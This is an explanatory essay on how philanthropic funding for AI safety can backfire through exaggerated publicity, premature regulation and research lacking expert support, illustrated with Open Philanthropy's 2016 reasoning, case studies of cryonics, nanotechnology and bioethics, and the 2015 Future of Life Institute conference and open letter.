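# How Grants for AI Safety Can Do Harm

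## The warning of 2016 and the three ways a grant can backfire

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm through accidents, deliberate misuse or loss of human control. In its early years the field depended largely on philanthropy, and its biggest funder has been Open Philanthropy, a foundation that draws mainly on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. (The foundation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.) An AI safety grant can make the risks of AI harder to reduce than they would have been without it, which is worse than the usual worry that a grant will achieve nothing.

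Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in May 2016. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky explained that decision and described how well-meant spending could backfire. The harms he described fall into three kinds. Public warnings can misrepresent the risk and lead to bad regulation. Grants can fund research that leading scientists do not respect, which damages the reputation of related work. The field can also lose the trust of those scientists, whose help it needs.

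### A field of two institutes

In 2014, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, did nearly all the work on AI safety. Together they spent $1.75 million that year, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Spending roughly doubled to $3.3 million in 2015 and reached perhaps $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had some explicit AI safety programme. Most of those programmes were tiny. MIRI, still the largest technical group at the end of 2016, had seven research fellows. The totals are rough because they leave out mainstream computer science that might prove relevant and assume that every researcher in industry costs about $300,000 a year.

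Very few people were paying for this. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit, which used it for a grants competition that Open Philanthropy topped up. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on Musk's scale, and by 2016 Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a new non-profit laboratory. Open Philanthropy itself recommended about $11 million in AI risk grants in 2016, as Open Philanthropy reported in its review of the year. That is more than AI Impacts' estimate of everything the field spent in those twelve months. (The comparison is a little unfair, since a grant pays for work in later years and AI Impacts counted money when people spent it. Still, one foundation's decisions were about as large as the field.)

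A field's size matters here because it affects how outsiders form an opinion of it. 80,000 Hours is a careers-advice group in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and from which many early donors and researchers in AI safety came. Its article *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* describes what it calls fragile fields, which have no established reputation, no agreed experts and no easy way to tell whether their work is succeeding. People therefore judge such a field by whoever they happen to have met or read. A bad project in global health does little harm to that field's reputation, because the field is enormous and can often measure its results. In a field with a few dozen papers, any one of them may be the first that a promising graduate student reads, and ten mediocre papers can weaken the impression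 left by five good ones.

First impressions also stick. Early on, 80,000 Hours promoted taking a well-paid job to give the money away, because the idea brought easy publicity. People still think this is its main advice, despite years of statements to the contrary. The case that a field can be fragile rests on reasoning and anecdotes like this one, and nobody has measured how much one bad project harms a small field.

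### From publicity to hostility

Karnofsky expected AI's effects to be positive on the whole, and he put the chance of "transformative AI" arriving within 20 years at 10% or more. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined that term as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted more people to take the risks seriously, but he feared what could happen in the process.

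The three harms can follow one another when a funder pays for work that raises the profile of AI risk. The first is non-nuanced messaging, in which the speaker or the reporter leaves out the uncertainty, conditions or benefits that the evidence calls for. Politicians respond to the exaggerated message with premature regulation, adopting rules before anyone understands the risk or the remedy well enough for rules to help. AI researchers who oppose those rules then become hostile to discussing risk at all.

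Karnofsky believed that the early part of this had already happened "to some degree", in that efforts to raise the profile of AI risk had contributed to inaccurate coverage. He added that researchers may turn hostile if they merely *perceive* that people who talk about risk are making regulation more likely. This could happen without any new law, so a funder that saw no new laws could wrongly conclude that its publicity had done no harm.

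His view of the press was an impression, but his colleagues shared it. When Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Life Institute $100,000 for general support in 2016, it described media discussion of AI risk as often unclear and poorly informed. The institute planned a news operation with two staff, at about $150,000 a year. Open Philanthropy thought a good news operation could improve the coverage, but doubted this one would, based on what the institute had published so far. It made the grant anyway, mostly because of the institute's other work.

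Grants can also create bad incentives. Karnofsky raised this concern about the misuse of AI in particular, such as an authoritarian government or a terrorist group using it as a weapon. He worried that if Open Philanthropy paid people to think and talk about misuse, they would have reason to draw as much attention to it as possible. This can go wrong even if everyone is honest and the funder asks for nuance, because an analyst who finds an alarming scenario gets more readers, more invitations and perhaps the next grant, while one who concludes that governments should leave the matter alone for a decade gets much less.

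All of this counts as harm only if the regulation would be bad, and Karnofsky openly assumed it would be. His impression, which was specific to the AI of 2016, was that government regulation would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, because it would slow down systems that did a lot of good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. A donor who thinks that regulation is overdue can accept every causal step above and still want the publicity, because it would lead to rules the donor favors. The last step would still do harm, though, because researchers can resent a good law as much as a bad one, and the field needs their help.

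He also did not conclude that funders should keep quiet. He thought attention had already grown so much that premature regulation was a real risk whatever Open Philanthropy did. He was therefore interested in supporting institutions that could say credibly and publicly whether and when governments should intervene, even if they only argued against intervention for the foreseeable future. Silence can also do harm, because if careful people stay out of a public argument that is going on anyway, they leave it to less careful people. AI Impacts noted in early 2017 that there was little outreach focused on AI safety, largely because every organisation was being careful not to frame the issue badly, and suggested that someone might usefully fill the gap.

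### The more hopeful view of 2015

A year earlier, the same foundation had been less worried about regulation. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a short investigation with almost the same title as the later post, also said that advocating regulation would be premature and that work in the field might bring it on. But it guessed that funding the field would, on balance, make bad regulation less likely. More careful thought about policy should mean that governments regulate only if necessary. Governments might eventually regulate AI even if funders took no interest, and earlier thinking would then make for better rules. Technical research seemed especially unlikely to lead to bad regulation, because the public would feel less need for a law if it saw computer scientists working on the risks. Open Philanthropy repeated the conclusion that year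 when it explained its contribution to the grants competition.

These were guesses, as Open Philanthropy acknowledged. The argument from thoughtful attention is the weakest because it assumes that grant recipients will be thoughtful, and the incentive Karnofsky described a year later discourages this. The argument about technical research is stronger, although Open Philanthropy conceded that such research could also draw attention to safety problems, making regulation more likely.

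The two documents are compatible if a grant can make premature regulation more or less likely depending on what it pays for. A grant for a proof about the behaviour of learning algorithms is unlikely to alarm a senator, but a grant to an institute that depends on press coverage might. If so, a funder has to assess the risk of premature regulation separately for each grant.

### Research without buy-in

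The other danger that Karnofsky described, which does not depend on publicity, is a premature research agenda. A research agenda is a list of problems that a group proposes to work on, with reasons why solving them would help. It is premature if a funder backs or promotes it before leading researchers in the relevant science have examined it and given it some support. Karnofsky asked for both "input" and "buy-in". Buy-in is more demanding because it means informed support, which a leading researcher might show by advising on the work, reviewing it or joining it. Without that support, he argued, encouraging a line of research could be worse than unproductive, because people might take *all* research on AI risk less seriously, including the parts that deserved better. Leading researchers are extremely busy, so thorough input from them is hard to get, and a funder in a hurry will tend to go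 without it.

Karnofsky himself is a well-documented example of someone writing off ideas this way. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which Open Philanthropy published in September 2016, he described how he first met MIRI's arguments in 2007 and set them aside for years. He felt unqualified to judge them, and was swayed most by the fact that nobody with impressive, relevant-seeming expertise endorsed the group. He inferred that the experts must have strong counterarguments that they weren't bothering to write down. From 2013 on, he got to know people who worked in machine learning and found instead that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject, or reluctant to discuss it for fear of looking unserious, and often had no concrete reason for dismissing it.

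This is good evidence that a lack of endorsements can lead a potential funder to reject an idea. It also complicates the case for requiring buy-in. In May 2016 Karnofsky warned against backing research that lacked the support of leading researchers. By September he thought that no academic field had the relevant expertise on AI risk, and that he should be slower to treat a lack of expert endorsement as a sign that an argument is wrong. Both views can be right, because endorsement can strongly influence whether other people listen to an unfamiliar idea even when it is a weak guide to whether the idea is true, as it is when experts have not looked at it. A funder who insists on buy-in protects the field's reputation but will sometimes turn down a correct idea that no prominent scientist has yet had time to consider. Whether to insist on it depends largely on how often that happens, which neither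 document establishes.

The trust of AI researchers was worth protecting because the plan depended on them. Karnofsky wanted leading researchers in AI and machine learning to take leading roles in thinking about the risks. In 2016 there was little overlap between them and the organisations that worried about AI, and their profession gave them little incentive to engage. The foundation's strategy was field-building, or spending to increase the number, quality or standing of people who work on a subject. Daniel Dewey, who ran the AI programme at Open Philanthropy, held in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) that academic machine learning already contained people with the right skills for the technical work. The difficulty was that the field needed professors who could host students, students who wanted to work on these problems, and workshops where they could meet, all at the same time.

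If professors decide that AI safety is for cranks or for people who want to regulate them, nobody will host the students. More money would not obviously fix that, and their opinion may take a generation of students to change. Loss of trust is therefore the most lasting of the three kinds of damage, and either an exaggerated news story or an unrespected agenda can cause it.

### Twenty-five conversations

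Open Philanthropy tried to find out how hostile AI researchers already were. In the couple of months before the post, its staff approached researchers they had no strong relationship with, and made a particular effort to reach sceptics and likely critics. They asked for 35 conversations and had 25. About three-fourths were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories, and the rest were with students and junior researchers at leading departments and laboratories.

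Karnofsky reported that a couple of the researchers were highly sceptical, fewer than he had expected. Most had not spent much time on the question, but the views they did have seemed broadly supportive of the foundation's goals. The foundation came away slightly more positive about its plans.

But a few high-profile researchers whom the staff expected to be sceptical declined to talk, which biases the sample towards people less likely to object. If "a couple" means two, 8% of the people interviewed were strong sceptics. As a rough upper bound, if all ten people who weren't interviewed were strong sceptics too, the share would rise to 12 in 35, or about a third. The true figure was surely lower (some of the ten may just have been busy), but the interviews don't show where in that range it lay.

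There are two other reasons to be less confident. The interviewers came from a foundation that had already funded some AI research and hoped to fund more, so researchers were less likely to voice their harshest opinions. And mild approval from someone who has hardly considered a subject is much weaker than buy-in. It shows that the researchers were receptive in 2016, but not that they would have stayed friendly through bad press or a clumsy bill. A year later, Dewey gave an encouraging report that he and his colleagues were finding common ground more easily than they had expected as they talked to more AI researchers, though his evidence came partly from people who had taken the foundation's money or hoped to.

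### What a small chance of damage costs

Karnofsky gave no numbers for any of these dangers. A hypothetical example shows why even an unlikely danger can determine whether a grant is worth making.

Suppose that a field will produce 100 units of value, in whatever unit one likes, and that a grant would add 2. Suppose also that the grant carries a 5% chance of a blunder so bad that the field's output falls by half. The expected loss is 5% of 50, or 2.5 units. Set against the gain of 2, the grant loses half a unit on average, even though it goes well 19 times in 20. The break-even chance of a blunder is the gain divided by the size of the possible loss:

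2 ÷ 50 = 4%

The grant is worth making only below the 4% threshold. The threshold is so low because a grant's size limits the good it can do, but it can also damage work that the funder didn't pay for.

The break-even chance depends heavily on the example's assumptions. If a blunder would destroy only a tenth of the field's output, the chance rises to 20%. If instead the field will produce only 10 units, so that a grant worth 2 is a big addition, it rises to 40%. The 100 units have to include everything the field might produce over the following decades, which is where most of the value lies for a funder engaged in field-building. The second result would therefore justify boldness in a tiny field only if nothing were at stake beyond the work already under way.

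The example also leaves out the chance that a grant helps the whole field. A grant to a respected professor might make the subject respectable and raise everyone's output. If there is a 5% chance of this adding 50 units to the field's 100, the expected gain of 2.5 units cancels the expected loss, so the grant is again worth 2 units. Karnofsky was making roughly this bet. He thought Open Philanthropy was unusually well placed to avoid the pitfalls because it had connections both to AI researchers and to the people most worried about the risks, and he set out working principles for avoiding them. He also admitted that those connections could be an echo chamber, in which effective altruists and close advisers reinforced the foundation's belief that the cause was important.

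Nobody can measure most of the quantities in this calculation. There is no long record of similar grants to show how often one goes badly wrong, so a funder cannot tell a 3% chance from a 6% chance, and in the example that difference decides whether to make the grant. The value of the field's future work is also unknown. Even the 2 units are a guess. In its review of 2016, Open Philanthropy wrote that it could not yet point to any tangible impact from its AI grants.

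A grant's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. By 2016 AI risk had already drawn press attention through Musk's donation and through *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Some exaggerated coverage would have appeared even if Open Philanthropy had spent nothing on the subject, so it is responsible only for the additional coverage. Dewey acknowledged that a funder trying to influence the long-term future can't run several experiments and see which one works. His substitute was to track how the field grew over time. That gives a funder something to count, but the number of researchers can rise for years while the best people in the science quietly decide to stay away.

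## Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology: publicity before research

AI safety had no long record of grants to learn from, so Open Philanthropy looked at the history of other fields. Luke Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, described how several young fields of research and advocacy had grown. He chose them partly because they resembled the AI safety field as the foundation saw it in mid-2016. (He had previously directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so he knew a small outsider field from the inside.)

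Two of the fields Muehlhauser studied, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, grew especially slowly. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal for tiny machines that would build things out of individual atoms. Muehlhauser thought that advocates of both might have stunted their own fields. They appealed to the public before they had done much technical work, and they disparaged the nearest established science, which was cryobiology (the study of life at low temperatures) for cryonics and chemistry for nanotechnology. The established scientists then shut them out. Karnofsky had feared a similar loss of trust among scientists in AI.

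Muehlhauser was "very uncertain" that any of this had much effect on how fast the fields grew. Other sources confirm much of the hostility but offer far weaker evidence that it held the fields back.

### What the advocates promised, and who paid

Cryonics began with a popular book, *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964), by Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher in Michigan. Biologists had been able to freeze and revive sperm since 1949, and Ettinger argued that preserving organs and whole people was largely a matter of scale. According to Song and Dever's *Brain Freeze*, he thought freezing might within five years become the normal way to end a life.

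In 1967 the Cryonics Society of California froze its first client, a psychology professor named James Bedford. The team injected antifreeze into his arteries without first draining the blood, according to Inside Science. The society relied on relatives to keep paying for refrigeration, but they usually stopped after a year or two. The society soon closed, and all its clients thawed except Bedford, whose body is still in storage. Cryonics companies had preserved only about 250 people by the time Muehlhauser wrote.

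Eric Drexler brought molecular nanotechnology to the public in much the same way. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he described "assemblers", machines that would build nearly anything the laws of nature allow by bonding atoms together a few at a time. He set out the idea rigorously only about six years later, according to a sympathetic article in the magazine The New Atlantis.

Muehlhauser found that both fields had survived largely on philanthropy, but this leaves out cryonics customers, who have covered much of the cost of storage since the 1970s, often through life insurance. In the late 1960s two Texas millionaires, Harlan Lane and Don Yarborough, funded cryonics-related research by John Baust, a cryobiologist who later became president of the cryobiologists' professional society. But there was never much money. In 1974 another cryobiologist, Jerome Sherman, offered to test and improve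 the freezing methods, and the cryonicists turned him down because they couldn't afford it.

### How cryobiologists turned against cryonics

Mike Darwin's *Cold War* (1991) is the fullest history of this quarrel. Darwin, a cryonicist who had been president of Alcor, the largest cryonics organisation, warned readers that he was one of the "generals" in the quarrel. Muehlhauser took most of his list of the cryobiologists' hostile acts from this article, and noted that Darwin might be biased.

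Darwin's account begins with scientists who were friendly to cryonicists. When cryonicists in New York had to freeze a man at short notice in July 1968, they telephoned the cryobiologist Arthur Rowe, who gave them practical advice. Rowe later became known for saying that believing in cryonics was like believing one could turn hamburger back into a cow. In March 1969 five cryobiologists still sat on the cryonics societies' scientific advisory council. Ettinger's book had been out for five years by then, so publicity alone had not turned all cryobiologists against cryonics.

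The mood changed within about a year, and by early 1970 colleagues had pressed every cryobiologist on the council to resign. They also criticized one of them, Armand Karow, for naming the Cryonics Society of New York as a funder of his research on freezing rat hearts. Karow told Darwin he believed he had lost a seat on the editorial board of *Cryobiology* because of his link to the society, and that he had "learned his lesson". Muehlhauser wrote more broadly that cryobiologists denied promotion within their societies to colleagues linked to cryonics. Darwin's example is one man's opinion about one post. If Karow was right, though, it is an unusually direct case of a grant doing harm, because his link to the donors damaged his standing and drove him away from their cause.

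Darwin also alleged that in the late 1970s the society's president, Harold Meryman, approached Minnesota Valley Engineering, which made the containers that cryonicists used for whole bodies. Meryman reportedly threatened to end the firm's membership, refuse its advertisements and organise a boycott unless it stopped supplying cryonicists. According to Darwin, the firm gave in and cryonicists had no reliable commercial supplier for nearly a decade, which is partly why one group began to build its own vessels. His source was a manager at the firm who wanted to stay anonymous.

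The society's rule against cryonicists is much easier to confirm. In July 1982 Meryman tried to pass new bylaws at a meeting that lacked a quorum. A cryonicist member objected, and the society balloted its whole membership instead. The magazine *Cryonics* (1983) conceded that the vote "went heavily against us". Under the Society for Cryobiology's *Bylaws* (1995), the governors could refuse or expel, by a two-thirds vote, anyone whose conduct they considered harmful to the society, including people who promoted "freezing deceased persons in anticipation of their reanimation". The rule did not bar cryonicists automatically. The society removed it in December 2017 and the next year adopted a milder statement, which called cryonics "an act of speculation or hope, not science".

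The board also rejected sound work. In 1985 cryonicists presented research on cooling dogs and replacing their blood, which Darwin described as unrelated to cryonics. They agreed to leave their institution and funders off the paper at the request of the society's president and treasurer. The board still voted ten to zero, with one abstention, not to publish the abstracts, on the grounds that this would harm the society.

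Peter Mazur, one of the directors, explained the reasoning in a letter to the society's lawyer. He thought cryonics had no scientific validity, and he disliked the press attention and the fact that cryonicists charged for their services. He also feared that association with them would damage "a legitimate field of science" and the careers of the society's members, and that some might leave the society, which had only about 300 members. Cryobiology was a fragile field in 80,000 Hours' sense of the term, and its leaders were guarding its reputation as Karnofsky wanted AI safety funders to guard theirs.

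Publicity annoyed these scientists. David Pegg, a leading researcher on preserving organs, complained in 1989 that the press ignored his serious work in favour of the "cadaver freezers". Muehlhauser also said that some scientists wrongly suspected the coverage had brought in a lot of money.

There is less evidence that cryonicists provoked the hostility by disparaging cryobiology. Darwin maintained that their criticism was "very mild" until the mid-1970s and turned aggressive only in the mid-1980s, after the society had changed its bylaws. In his account the exclusion came before the aggressive criticism, whereas Muehlhauser puts the criticism first. Darwin had an incentive to remember his own side as polite, and the same article calls cryobiology "a drab, overspecialized discipline". But the article dates from 1991, so that insult cannot explain the 1982 vote.

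A blogger who compiled the *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics* (2010) found no source for them except Alcor's website. The bylaw is certain because it appears in the society's own copy, but the evidence for the boycott and the lost editorial post is what people told Darwin.

### Drexler, Smalley and the federal money

Unlike cryonics, nanotechnology gave its name to a government programme with heavy funding. President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and President George W. Bush signed an act in December 2003 that gave it a basis in law. Muehlhauser, who wrongly wrote that Bush created the initiative in 2003, also wrote that it largely excluded Drexler and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. An open letter by Drexler on the Foresight Institute's website lists among its references an October 2000 article, "Crafting A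 National Nanotechnology Effort", which quoted the chemist Richard Smalley.

Smalley, a Nobel laureate at Rice University, was Drexler's most prominent scientific critic. In 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible because a machine would need "magic fingers" to put every atom in its place, and there was not enough room for them at that scale. Drexler replied in April 2003 that no serious proposal had ever needed such fingers.

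The two men debated that December in *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society. Baum (2003) introduced them as two of nanotechnology's biggest advocates in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Each accused the other of endangering support for research by how he portrayed the field to the public. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler chaired, claimed that Smalley now accepted that an assembler could do precise chemistry with something like enzymes. Smalley had not accepted the kind of assembler Drexler proposed.

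Disparagement is easy to find in the dispute over nanotechnology. The blog post *Clash of the Nanotech Titans* (2003) reported that Drexler and his followers considered Smalley a dinosaur who was out of his depth. The institute's notice of the exchange, *Nobel Winner Smalley Responds to Drexler's Challenge*, was subtitled "Fails to Defend National Nanotech Policy".

But the 2003 exchange came too late to have caused Drexler's exclusion from the federal programme, which was by then about three years old and already ran without him. On the day the exchange appeared, KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003) described American policy as one that "excludes molecular assembly". Muehlhauser's date for the programme matters because, if it had begun in 2003, it would be easy to blame the public quarrel for Drexler's exclusion. Earlier friction with chemists may well have played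 a part.

Drexler's publicity may even have helped to raise the money. According to The New Atlantis, lawmakers who discussed the promise of nanotechnology were thinking of his vision, and believed that they were investing in it. The mainstream industry's aims were much more modest, such as stain-resistant trousers, and its spokesman Mark Modzelewski dismissed Drexler's ideas as "fantasies". (The article took Drexler's side, and held that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him.)

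A critic of government funding for AI safety draws a different lesson from this history. He thinks a big public funder such as the National Science Foundation derails a small field by changing what its researchers are rewarded for, and that this happened to nanotechnology. He offered this as a rough impression, without detailed evidence, but it fits the sequence of events at least as well as Muehlhauser's account. A chemist could qualify for federal money by doing useful work on materials, and had little to gain from attempting an assembler.

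Both explanations could be true, since the money also gave chemists a reason to keep their distance from Drexler. But they suggest different precautions. If hostility did the damage, a donor should hold back publicity until the technical work can support it. If government money did it, the publicity was dangerous because it succeeded, and a donor who raises a field's profile may cause a much larger funder with other aims to take it over. Government money can't explain why cryonics stalled, since cryonics received no comparable public funding.

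### Did hostility slow the fields down?

A simpler explanation for the slow growth is that the central claims were doubtful. Muehlhauser acknowledged that this might account for all of it.

In cryonics the evidence for this is strong. Nobody has revived a complex animal after the full procedure. Freezing a kidney leaves most of its cells intact, but the ice tears the connections between them and the organ fails after thawing. Song and Dever also describe experiments from the 1980s in which Darwin and a colleague delayed preserving cats' brains after the heart had stopped. A 30-minute wait caused extensive damage to the synapses, the connections between nerve cells that are thought to store memories. Human patients often wait much longer. Song makes this assessment as a practitioner who has won prizes for preserving animal brains.

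The case against assemblers is harder to judge. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that assemblers would be helping to fight poverty and disease by the 2020s. Nobody has built one, which could mean that Smalley was right, or that Drexler was right but hardly anyone funded the work.

Funders sometimes support technologies that may never be feasible. Darwin pointed out that governments had spent $20 billion on fusion power over 40 years without learning whether it would ever be practical. But fusion had the support of established physicists, so the comparison could equally show how much such support helps a speculative idea.

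Some of the hostility was also to the goal itself, not to the advocates' manners. In 1978 Meryman wrote that he found the goal of freezing humans "deeply disturbing" and feared that success would do society more harm than good. Better technical papers would not have won him over and might have alarmed him more.

Muehlhauser's other cases give further reason for doubt. Law and economics, which applies economic analysis to legal questions, grew even though its proponents showed very little tact. Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago Law School, recalled that people like Richard Posner would study family law for six weeks and then publish articles explaining why everyone in the subject was "100 percent wrong". Baird joked that the specialists replied that they were only 80 percent wrong. By the 1980s the approach was entering the mainstream of academic law. Its founders had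 insulted scholars in neighbouring fields as freely as the nanotechnologists had, but they had also produced work that those scholars felt obliged to answer, and they worked inside law schools with generous funding.

Early publicity does not always prevent later growth either. Philanthropists supported Rachel Carson's popular book *Silent Spring*, and environmentalism went on to grow enormously. This shows that a popular book can build a movement, but it is weak evidence about research fields, because environmentalism needed voters and members more than it needed the goodwill of one group of scientists.

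Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology both had early publicity, bad relations with neighbouring fields and doubtful claims. Because the two cases share all the suspected causes, they can't show which cause mattered. A better test, which Muehlhauser did not attempt, would compare fields that sought press coverage with fields that made equally doubtful claims but did not seek it.

Darwin also reported that veterans of the movement, including Ettinger, believed they could have won the cryobiologists' support, or at least their silence, if cryonics had made enough money to fund mainstream research. Several of its later critics had once accepted its money or offered it advice. Karow's experience suggests that this approach had limits, because a donor with a poor reputation can harm the scientists it pays. A larger sum spread over more laboratories might have made the association respectable, but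 the cryonicists never had enough money to test this.

### Bioethics and the doctors

Bioethics is the best evidence in Muehlhauser's report that a field can flourish despite objections from people in neighbouring fields. Until the 1960s, American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics. Heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment then raised questions that most doctors regarded as a distraction from their work. Theologians and philosophers took up those questions full time. Many doctors resented this because they thought medical expertise was necessary for such judgements, and perhaps sufficient.

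Philanthropists paid for much of the new field, with some help from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency. The Rockefeller Foundation gave substantial early support to the Hastings Center, the first major institute for bioethics, and the Kennedy Foundation funded the Kennedy Institute of Ethics in 1971. Within three years the Kennedy Institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Muehlhauser estimated the total at $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and thought the money had probably played a major role in transforming medical ethics. He could not say how the field would have developed without it, but his reading suggested it would have grown much more slowly.

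The results were large. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, the share requiring one was 84%. Courts and government commissions turned to the bioethicists for expertise in the 1970s and 1980s. Early staff at the Kennedy Institute wrote much of the *Belmont Report*, an influential statement of principles for research on human subjects.

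The doctors' resentment had so little effect because the American medical profession had not claimed authority over medical ethics. Muehlhauser found the best account of this in Baker's history *Before Bioethics* (2013). From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association left ethical judgements to individual doctors, so legislators and judges had to look elsewhere for authority. In Britain and the Netherlands, where medical societies had kept their authority, bioethicists remained second-tier. This comparison makes the explanation more convincing, because new medical technology was unsettling doctors in Europe too.

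Bioethicists could also work without doctors' help. A philosopher can write a textbook or advise a commission whether or not surgeons approve, but cryonicists needed people who understood freezing damage, and Drexler needed chemists. AI safety in 2016 needed machine-learning professors for its technical research, and they could refuse to take part. But people who wanted to advise governments did not need the professors' permission, and could become the recognised experts if nobody else wanted the job.

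Success of that kind is also risky. The first bioethicists tended to be more cautious than doctors about new treatments, and people still dispute whether their rise did more good than harm. The field has since become more varied, but the laws and court decisions its founders influenced still have an outsized effect.

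## The 2015 grants competition of the Future of Life Institute

AI risk, like cryonics and nanotechnology, became famous before many scientists worked on it. In October 2014 Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". He added that he was increasingly inclined to want "some regulatory oversight", according to ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"*. The physicist Stephen Hawking, who like Musk was not an AI researcher, warned soon afterwards that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", a line The Conversation quoted in January 2015.

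In January 2015, Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, then run entirely by volunteers, for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute had already begun to win over leading AI researchers, first with a private conference and then with an open letter that thousands of people signed. It then asked experts to choose which projects to fund. This was a year before Karnofsky warned against backing research without buy-in, so it is an early test of his advice.

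### How AI researchers reacted to the warnings

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known reply. In a February 2015 interview in Jezebel, *The case against killer robots*, he compared working on evil AI to working on overpopulation on Mars. He said evil AI might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, but he did not know how to work on it productively now. He repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that he did not object to people starting committees to study the risk but did not want to be on one.

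Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, was more scornful. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quoted a post, which LeCun had marked as not really serious, saying that a robot takeover would require "many stupid engineering mistakes". He compared it to building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. City AM's *Phew! Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat* covered a question-and-answer session in which he conceded that an existential threat was not impossible, but thought people would have to be "very stupid" to let it happen. MIT Technology Review introduced an interview with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, by remarking that the direst statements about AI sounded overblown to many people developing the technology.

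In October 2015, Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz agreed with all of this but still wanted someone to study the risk. Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, and Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, was a former president. In *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015), they observed that the warnings came mostly from outside computer science. They doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which each AI system designs a cleverer one, because the idea conflicted with what computer scientists knew about the limits of computation. Yet they thought their colleagues must keep investigating how people might lose control of AI, even if the risk was very small and far off.

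Dietterich and Horvitz were more concerned about five nearer-term problems. AI software could have bugs, and criminals could attack it. A system could follow an instruction too literally, as when a passenger tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as quickly as possible and it drives at 125 miles an hour. People could make mistakes when they suddenly took over from a machine, as some airline pilots had. The fifth problem was the effect of automation on jobs and wages. By then the institute was funding research on many of these problems, including a project of Dietterich's.

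Other critics thought the warnings were damaging the field. TechCrunch's *Stop Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused Musk, Hawking, Bill Gates and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak of "poisoning the well" out of fear of something they did not understand. A university AI laboratory put the article on its website.

This irritation resembles the hostility that Karnofsky feared, but none of these researchers refused to work on safety *because* of the publicity. Ng's reason for not working on it was that he saw no way to make progress, and he might have said the same if Musk had never mentioned the subject. These were also only a few prominent people who chose to speak, so we can't tell from their comments how common the annoyance was.

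### The conference and the letter

On 2 January 2015 about 70 people arrived at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a three-day conference. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute, helped pay for it. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific organising committee that included Horvitz, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. The institute invited no journalists and barred participants from repeating one another's remarks without permission, so that people could speak frankly. Participants spent as much of the programme on jobs and the law as on whether an intelligence explosion was possible. Musk spoke in the session on that question.

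The letter followed on 11 January with over 70 initial signatories, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which also supported the conference. Its text, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and optimistic. The signatories agreed that AI was progressing steadily and could bring huge benefits, and they recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". They attached a longer document with examples of such research. They did not ask for a slowdown or for regulation.

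Almost anyone in the field could sign that. LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton (another pioneer of deep learning) did, as did Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI and another sceptic about superintelligence. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, also signed, and they were among the people most worried about superintelligence. By the time the AAAI reprinted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) in its magazine, nearly 7,000 people had signed, including many of the society's fellows.

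Because the text was so mild, it attracted a wide range of signatures, but each of them proved little. LeCun's mockery of the "AI Apocalypse" came a year after he signed, and he was not being inconsistent, since he had never agreed that an apocalypse was likely. (The institute's letter of 2023 asked for much more.)

### What reporters made of it

The press covered the mildly worded letter under dramatic headlines. The technology site CNET ran *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015), and BBC News ran *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, although the experts had asked for more research. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) complained that neither story quoted anyone who had worked on the letter. In an interview for that article, Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist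 who had contributed to the letter, said its purpose was to calm the hysteria and draw attention to nearer problems. The coverage alarmed Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders.

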